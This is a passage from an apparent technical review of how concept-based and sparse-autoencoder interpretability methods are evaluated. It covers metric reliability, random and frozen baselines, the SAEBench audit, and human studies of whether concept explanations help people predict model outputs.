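Li and colleagues also tested the measures themselves, using methods psychologists use to test questionnaires. They compared seven measures of faithfulness, based on adding or removing a concept, with seven automatic measures of readability, or how easily a person can understand a concept. Their main test used 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder units from the small language model Pythia-70M.

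They measured reliability in two ways. For test-retest reliability, they calculated each measure twice and correlated the results. For subset consistency, they split the text into ten batches and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when concepts that score high in one batch also score high in the others. The usual minimum for both is 0.9.

Four of the 14 measures failed:

- The language-model score, the standard test of unit descriptions, gave different results when repeated.
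- The effect of a small addition on the loss varied too much between batches.
- UCI and UMass, two readability measures that count how often words occur together, also varied too much between batches.

Input readability concerns the words that activate a concept, and output readability concerns the words the concept makes more likely. Embedding measures compare the vectors that another language model assigns to these words. To test the validity of the readability measures, the researchers compared them with ratings from three people who did not know which method had produced each concept.

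| Readability measure | Reliable? | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model score | No | 0.67 (input) |
| Cosine similarity of input words | Yes | 0.70 (input) |
| Distance between input words | Yes | 0.26 (input) |
| Cosine similarity of output words | Yes | 0.80 (output) |
| Distance between output words | Yes | 0.76 (output) |

The distance between input words is reliable but not valid, since it gives consistent results that barely match people's judgment. The language-model score agreed with people almost as well as the best input measure but varies between runs, so averaging repeated runs might make it usable. Li and colleagues recommend cosine similarity as a cheap substitute for human ratings, especially when there are many concepts.

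Six faithfulness measures remained, but the evidence for them is weaker because people can't rate faithfulness by looking at a concept. The researchers could check only that these measures correlated moderately with one another (about 0.5 on average) and weakly with readability (0 to 0.3). Measures that edit the features in the same way can agree because they share the faults of that method. The weak correlation with readability still matters because it means an easily understood concept may have little effect on the model.

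### Why every score needs a control

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photos. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations appeared to correlate with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The paper calls this an easy case because the effect disappears after correcting for the number of tests. In harder cases, the effect is well above chance but no larger than in a randomised network, so a comparison with such a network is needed to show that the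 effect is misleading.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found the same problem in automatic descriptions of units. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and on properly trained ones, and the units got similar interpretability scores. According to a post in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other researchers think the result is valid but partly due to the scoring procedure. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, make the related criticism that a score based on written descriptions mixes the quality of the description with the interpretability of the unit.

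Different controls rule out different explanations of a high score:

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled concept labels | The fitting procedure produces the effect with any labels |
| Random directions with the same covariance as the features | Any typical direction has the effect |
| A network with random weights | The architecture and inputs are enough to produce the effect |
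| A network trained on another task | Any training produces the effect |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) puts its shuffled-label and random-direction controls through the same fitting and editing steps as the real concept. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls. It counts a result only if it exceeds 95% of the control results.

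*PhysSAE* also explains why shuffling alone can be too weak a control. The concepts in its data vary smoothly across space, and so do the outputs of an untrained network. Shuffling a concept's values destroys this smoothness, so every concept passed the shuffling test by a wide margin. Some might not have passed a comparison with an untrained network.

Controls can also show that a metric is poor. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, calculated several scores for trained sparse autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. One common score, which measures whether images that are close in the original features stay close, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Another, which measures whether a unit responds to similar images, barely differed between the three conditions.

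Only the researchers' own two scores dropped clearly on both datasets. One measures how well a small group of units matches a human concept label. The other, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast:

TAPAScore = change in units for the added attribute − change in units for the removed attribute

Suppose the group of units for "spotted" becomes active in 60 of 100 pairs and inactive in 5, a net change of 0.55. If the group for "solid" becomes inactive in 50 pairs and active in 10, its net change is −0.40, and the score is 0.95. Untrained and random units scored near zero. As their dictionaries grew, top-k autoencoders on CUB matched the labels better, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply, so many of the extra matches were probably coincidental. The score tests whether units respond to the attribute, but it doesn't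 test whether the model then uses those units.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the standard scores can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. Their three baselines train normally except for one restriction:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values.
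- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each unit activates stay random.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

The table compares the baselines with fully trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of units | 0.87 | 0.90 |
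| Sparse probing with one unit | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Guessing scores 0.5 in the interpretability and probing tests. In probing, the trained dictionary scored 0.22 above guessing, and the baseline scored 0.19 above it. Each dictionary had 73,728 units, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that with so many to choose from, some will match any concept by chance.

In the editing test, researchers replace the unit activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

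This score can be fairly high even when the dictionary is useless. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variation in the features and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 in editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. An edit that changes nothing preserves all the other facts, which probably accounts for most of that score.

The researchers also trained four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Each design explained 71% of the variance. The top-k autoencoder recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

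### The SAEBench audit

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six of its metrics in three ways.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each metric five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The results of two single runs must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation between runs before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

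| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one unit | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability of units | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one unit | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 units | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two metrics measure the effect of switching off selected units. Spurious correlation removal measures how much this reduces a bias in a probe, such as a link between profession and gender. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether this damages the probe for one class more than the probes for other classes.

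Chanin next tracked the scores during training, assuming that a good metric should not fall as an autoencoder improves. Both metrics fell during training when 500 units were switched off, so an untrained autoencoder would have scored higher than a trained one.

The third test used artificial data with known features and 35 autoencoders of varying quality. On tasks that combined several features, sparse probing scores had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 with how well the autoencoders had recovered the true features. The correlation was about zero for targeted probe perturbation with 10 units. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 with 10 units but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 units, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

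Chanin recommends against using either metric. The most reliable metric was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five. Even sae-probes was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. Chanin trained four such variants with three seeds each, and on several metrics a different variant scored best for each seed. Chanin could not use the artificial data to test the interpretability and editing metrics, which need real text or a real language model.

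The probing gap of 0.03 between the random baseline and the trained dictionary is below Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for single runs of that metric. The interpretability gap is also 0.03, but it is above its threshold of 0.016 and may be real. These thresholds do not include variation between training runs, which was about 0.05 for editing in Korznikov and colleagues' study.

### What a strong random baseline implies

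If a partly random dictionary scores 0.69, a trained dictionary's score of 0.72 is weak evidence that its directions are meaningful, though they may still be. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of sparse autoencoders. In their repeated runs, the trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The baselines are also only partly random, because all three learn from the features of a trained language model. The frozen decoder learns when to activate each unit, and the frozen encoder learns the directions. A soft-frozen direction can learn a lot about a concept, because it can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that point. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about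 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder had the best editing score, but that score is weak evidence about purely random directions, which scored 0.55 to 0.56 in the same test.

Another response is to look for tests that random dictionaries fail. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained autoencoders with different seeds on two image models and matched their units by direction. For each pair, Li removed each unit's contribution in turn and recorded how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second autoencoder had random directions.

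The 0% pass rate for random directions is unsurprising. For two removals to agree this closely at the edited layer, their directions need a cosine similarity of at least 0.87, which random directions almost never reach. The pass rate for trained pairs is more informative because it shows that many units have a reproducible effect on the model, although at least 30% of matched pairs failed in every setting. Passing does not confirm that a unit's name is correct.

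Units that recur across seeds also tend to matter more to the model's predictions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a unit had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most units recurred in either nearly all runs or almost none. Masking recurring units damaged the model's predictions far more than masking four times as many non-recurring ones. The non-recurring units activate about 40% as often, but masking four times as many more than made up for this.

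### A minimum protocol

A claim that a model uses a concept should pass at least these checks:

1. **A held-out set.** Researchers should fit directions, match units and rank concepts on one set of inputs, then calculate the final scores on another. Otherwise, the best of thousands of units may win by luck.
2. **Random concepts.** They should repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels and with random directions that have the same covariance as the features. The real concept should exceed at least 95% of these results, with a stricter limit when there are many concepts.
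3. **A randomised model.** They should run the same analysis on an untrained network of the same design. For a sparse autoencoder, they should also train the frozen baselines on the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a randomised network a low bar, so passing this check is necessary but far from sufficient.
4. **Several seeds.** They should repeat both the training and the evaluation, and report the spread. Three seeds are enough to reveal a winner that changes from run to run, but they give only a rough estimate of the variation.
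5. **An intervention with realistic features.** They should replace the concept's value with one from a real input that lacks the concept, and check that the edited features resemble those of real inputs. A random edit of the same size should have a smaller effect on the output.

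## Testing whether people can use a concept explanation

An explanation can match the model exactly and still be useless to its reader, for example because it lists 112 concepts. Tests of faithfulness that use no people can't detect this problem. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense can't reveal that it is false, because false explanations can be convincing. If a classifier recognises scarlet macaws by the foliage behind them, an explanation that mentions red wings and curved beaks will still satisfy most birders, because they identify the bird that way themselves.

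### Four kinds of study

| Study | What participants do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score how clear or helpful an explanation is | People like it or believe they understand it | Whether they do understand it, and whether it is true |
| Naming or matching | Name a concept, or pick out examples of it | People can recognise the concept | Whether the model uses it |
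| Prediction | Predict the model's output on new inputs | People have learned how the model behaves | Whether this helps them in their work |
| Real task | Make decisions with the model's help | People decide better with the explanation | Why it helped, and whether it would help elsewhere |

Ratings are easy to collect, but people can give high ratings even without seeing an explanation. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked people who had played Blackjack with a model's advice to rate its explanations. With the more accurate of two models, players who saw only its suggested moves gave an average rating of 0.74 out of 1. Players who also saw its concepts gave 0.78, and some groups that could edit the concepts gave 0.74 or less.

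Matching studies have right and wrong answers. In one test by Sun and colleagues, 42 participants saw sets of four highlighted texts and looked for the one that did not share a concept with the others. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the researchers' own method, participants found the odd text 70% to 90% of the time on seven datasets. With three other methods, they found it 35% to 85% of the time.

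In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on images. Their 58 participants saw a photo with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with a third discovery method. ConEx starts with phrases that a language model generates and keeps those that a segmentation model can locate in photos. Its concepts should therefore be easy to recognise, even if the classifier does not rely on them.

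### How a prediction study works

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed a widely used design for prediction studies. They tested heat maps on 1,150 participants in three scenarios, and found that the maps' usefulness varied widely between scenarios. Other researchers have since applied the design to concepts:

1. Assign each participant to one type of explanation, or to a group that sees none.
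2. Check that participants understand the goal, which is to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong.
3. Show training images with the model's answers. Participants in the explanation groups also see an explanation of each answer.
4. Show new images without answers or explanations, and ask what the model will answer.
5. Compare the groups' accuracy.

People no longer see the explanations in step 4 because the explanations could reveal the answer. In the earlier three-species example, anyone who sees the model's total for each species can predict the output by picking the largest, without learning anything about how the model treats beaks or wings.

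Suppose the group without explanations predicts a bird classifier's output correctly 60% of the time, and the group with explanations does so 72% of the time, a gain of 12 percentage points. Colin and colleagues' utility score is the ratio of the two accuracies, 72 / 60 = 1.20. This ratio depends on how hard the task is. If the group without explanations is correct 90% of the time, the score cannot exceed 1.11, even if the group with explanations predicts every output correctly.

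Whether a 12-point gain could be luck depends mainly on the number of participants. Suppose each group has 30 people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 18 points. The standard error is then 18 / √30 ≈ 3.3 points for each group's average and about 4.6 points for the difference between the groups, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 21 points. If each person answers 21 questions, the 630 answers per group are not independent, because one person's answers tend to be good or bad together. Treating them as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 7 to 17 points.

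It also matters where the gain comes from. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 of 100 test photos, and the average participant's correct predictions divide like this:

| Group | When the classifier is right (80 photos) | When it is wrong (20 photos) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Explanations | 70 | 2 | 72 |

The explanations seem to have taught people to identify birds, which helps them predict the classifier's correct answers. But people became worse at predicting its mistakes, which users often most need to anticipate. A study should therefore report people's prediction accuracy separately for the classifier's correct answers and its mistakes.

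A third group that sees irrelevant highlights can show whether the content of the explanations matters. If that group reaches 66%, half of the 12-point gain may come from people looking at the photos more carefully.

### Prediction studies on discovered concepts

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test concepts found without concept labels. Its method selects a few internal features that are enough to reproduce a classifier's prediction. For each feature, it blurs parts of the image until the feature switches off, then draws boxes around the parts responsible.

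The researchers recruited 531 people and kept the 465 who passed their checks. Each participant went through three rounds, with 5, 10 and 15 training images, and predicted the output for seven images after each round. They could look back at the training images during the tests. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Classifier's task | No explanation | Simple heat maps | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
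|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68% | 63% | 69% | 61% | 85% |
| Otter or beaver | 89% | 89% | 86% | 89% | 98% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 86% | 80% | 80% | 78% | 84% |

The husky task tested whether people could discover a bias in the classifier. VisionLogic helped, with a utility score of 1.25 and a statistically significant gain over no explanation (p = 0.03). On the otter task, the gain over no explanation was not significant (p = 0.16), although VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT. Only 18 people saw its explanations for this task, and a starting accuracy of 89% left little room to improve.

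The fox task tested how well people understood the classifier's failures. Every group given explanations scored lower on average than the group without them, though the differences were not significant overall. These results are good evidence that discovered concepts can help people find a bias, but they provide no evidence that such concepts help people anticipate other kinds of mistake.

Sun and colleagues tested four explanation methods on text and reported gains with all of them. Their 24 participants predicted a classifier's output on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without an explanation and then with one. With the researchers' own method, participants' accuracy rose from 81% to 98% on the reviews and from 71% to 87% on the news articles.

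These gains are weaker evidence than VisionLogic's because participants saw the explanations for the same texts they were predicting. The explanations showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so participants could infer the answer from them. Participants also answered each question both before and after seeing the explanation, and no control group answered twice without one.

The differences between methods are small too. Each of the 20 questions had three answers per method, so 98.3% on the beer reviews means that 59 of 60 answers were correct. Cockatiel, a competing method, had 58 correct answers.

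Participants' confidence did not follow their accuracy. On the news articles, explanations from a method called Concept-Shap raised accuracy from 71% to 78%, but average confidence fell from 4.44 to 3.80. Researchers who measured only confidence would have concluded that these explanations made people worse at the task.

### How many concepts people can handle

The recommended limit of about 32 concepts per explanation, mentioned in earlier sections, comes from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of 125 people recruited online. Three groups of participants saw a photo of a scene and marked which concepts it showed from a list of 8, 16 or 32, depending on the group. The interface added up the weights of the marked concepts to score each of four scene types, and participants then chose the scene type they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene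 type instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photo | Share of the photo's concepts found | Accuracy in predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 72% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 57% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the researchers calculated the accuracy in the last column from the concepts participants marked, not from their final choice. Participants therefore did not have to do arithmetic, and the score measures whether they recognised the concepts well enough for the explanation to work.

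Participants saw the weights during the test, but this didn't reveal the answer because they had to supply the concept values themselves. The researchers used only photos for which correct concept labels would lead to the model's prediction, so perfect recognition would have given 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points came from mistakes in recognising concepts.

Concepts had little or no advantage over example images. The observed difference between 8 concepts and the examples was 4.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points because individual scores varied widely and each group had only about 31 people.

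The limit of 32 concepts comes mostly from participants' preferences. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model, then chose the one they liked best. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64.

As the list grew from 8 to 32 concepts, people found a smaller share of them, but their prediction accuracy barely changed. The study did not measure accuracy with longer lists, so its performance results do not support a sharp cutoff at 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers debugging a model might accept more complexity than these participants did. For people without that motive, 8 concepts took less than half as long as 32 and led to about the same prediction accuracy.

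### Working with a concept model

Furby and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on two tasks in which people made the final decision. In the first, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photos as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model trained on SkinCon gave a second opinion and displayed its concept scores, which the doctors could change. Half of the doctors also saw heat maps for the concepts.

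The doctors were right 78.3% of the time, while the model was right on 70% of the same photos. But every doctor saw concept explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped. Doctors who also saw heat maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those who didn't, but the difference was not significant with six people in each group.

The reported totals also allow an estimate of how often the doctors agreed with the model when it was wrong. They agreed with its first answer 77.5% of the time. With two possible diagnoses, the share of all decisions in which both were wrong is

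(30% + 77.5% − 78.3%) / 2 = 14.6%

where 30% is the model's error rate. The doctors therefore agreed with about half of the model's wrong answers. The model may have misled them, or the same photos may have been hard for both. A group of doctors working without the model would help to separate these explanations.

Seven of the doctors made 93 changes to concept scores, only 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. On photos where they made changes, doctors agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time, compared with 82% on the rest. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that editing concepts brought trust closer to the model's true accuracy of 70%. However, the doctors chose which photos to edit, so existing doubts about a diagnosis may have led them to examine and change its concepts.

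The second task, Blackjack, had a proper control group and 104 players without professional experience. The model recognised concepts such as the player's card total and then suggested a move. One version was right 98.9% of the time on test images and the other 81.3%. In the next table, accuracy is the share of moves that matched a standard strategy guide.

| What players saw | Better model: agreement / accuracy | Worse model: agreement / accuracy |
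|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 79.8% / 84.6% | 70.4% / 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 84.5% / 91.0% | 73.9% / 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts raised both agreement (p = 0.036) and accuracy (p = 0.042). These p-values come from one-tailed tests, which check only for improvement. Two-tailed tests, which also check for harm, would roughly double both values to above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study therefore provides some, but not strong, evidence that concepts help.

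Letting players edit the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit them did. Those 23 agreed with the model's final suggestion 83% of the time, compared with 77% for other players. With the better model, this extra agreement did not make them more accurate, and Furby and colleagues warn that editing can lead people to trust the model too much.

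People's edits usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers mostly stayed as accurate as before or got worse, improving only for the worse Blackjack model. But in simulated tests, where a program supplies the true concept values, the answers often improve. Furby and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people and models give concepts different importance. Another likely reason is that many edits were not corrections. The researchers classified 45 of the doctors' 93 changes as attempts to explore how the model reacts.

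Editing can work better in other applications. Furby and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mysore and colleagues in which people edited the concepts in a text recommender's profile of their interests, and recommendation accuracy improved by 20% to 47%.

### Language models in place of participants

Comparing many methods on many datasets would take thousands of human participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead. The main simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, first reads a description of a text classifier's task, with or without a list of the most important concepts for each class. In most versions, it then sees example texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each answer. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers on new texts shown without explanations. The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, methods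 and prompts for about $7.

Accuracies on different datasets aren't comparable, so they compared methods in pairs, counting each combination of settings as a vote for whichever method led to more accurate predictions. A method's rank depended on how many others it beat overall.

| Rank | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT also uses |
| 2 (tie) | Sparse autoencoder |
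| 2 (tie) | Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions |
| 4 | The classifier's original features, each treated as a concept |
| 5 | No explanation |
| 6 | Principal component analysis |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition |

The last two methods compress as much information as possible into a few directions, and their explanations ranked below giving no explanation. The autoencoder's rank may be too low because the researchers did not use the latest designs. They also found that listing the five words that most activate a concept worked better than matching the concept to a label written by another language model.

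Explanations improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". Given the real names, it could apparently classify the texts without using the concepts. People can do the same, so hiding class names might also make human studies more informative.

Two versions of Gemini 1.5 gave similar rankings on a subset of the experiments, with matrix factorisation first each time. This shows that the simulated users agree with one another, but ConSim did not compare them with people. Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which conclusions from simulated users tended to match those from human studies, but they acknowledge that they have not proved that people would rank these methods in the same order.

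Sun and colleagues did ask people to check a language model's work, but the model was summarizing concepts rather than predicting a classifier's output. Participants rated their agreement with the summaries at 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5, depending on the dataset. They saw each summary before judging it, which makes agreement easier than if they had written their own.

A simulated user may differ most from a person when explanations are long. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants missed more concepts as the list grew, but a language model simulating a user can read a long list without getting tired or bored. Until someone runs the same comparison with both people and simulated users, simulated users are best suited to narrowing down a large set of methods before a study with people.

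### Faults that inflate results

Without a control group, people's existing skill can look like a benefit of the explanation. The doctors who scored 78.3% might have done equally well without the explanation, so their score does not show that concepts helped them beat the model. Comparing the same people before and after an explanation does not fully solve this, because they also gain practice and a second look.

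If a study shows only photos that the classifier labels correctly, a birder can predict every label by naming the bird and ignoring the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues also restricted their photos, using only those where the explanation matches the model. This isolates the effect of list length but leaves out the cases in which the explanation would have misled people.

Testing only the clearest concepts can make a poor method look good. Suppose a method finds 20 concepts, and people choose the right example from four options 90% of the time for the best five but guess for the other 15, which makes them right 25% of the time. Average accuracy would be 90% on the best five but 41% on all 20. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in their matching test by including every concept each method found.

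People can appear to understand a model when the explanation reveals its output. The simplest remedy is to remove the explanation during the test. If it has to stay, researchers can show it to another group without the input. If that group predicts the output just as well, its members are reading the answer from the explanation, and the study provides little evidence about whether people could predict the model's output on their own.
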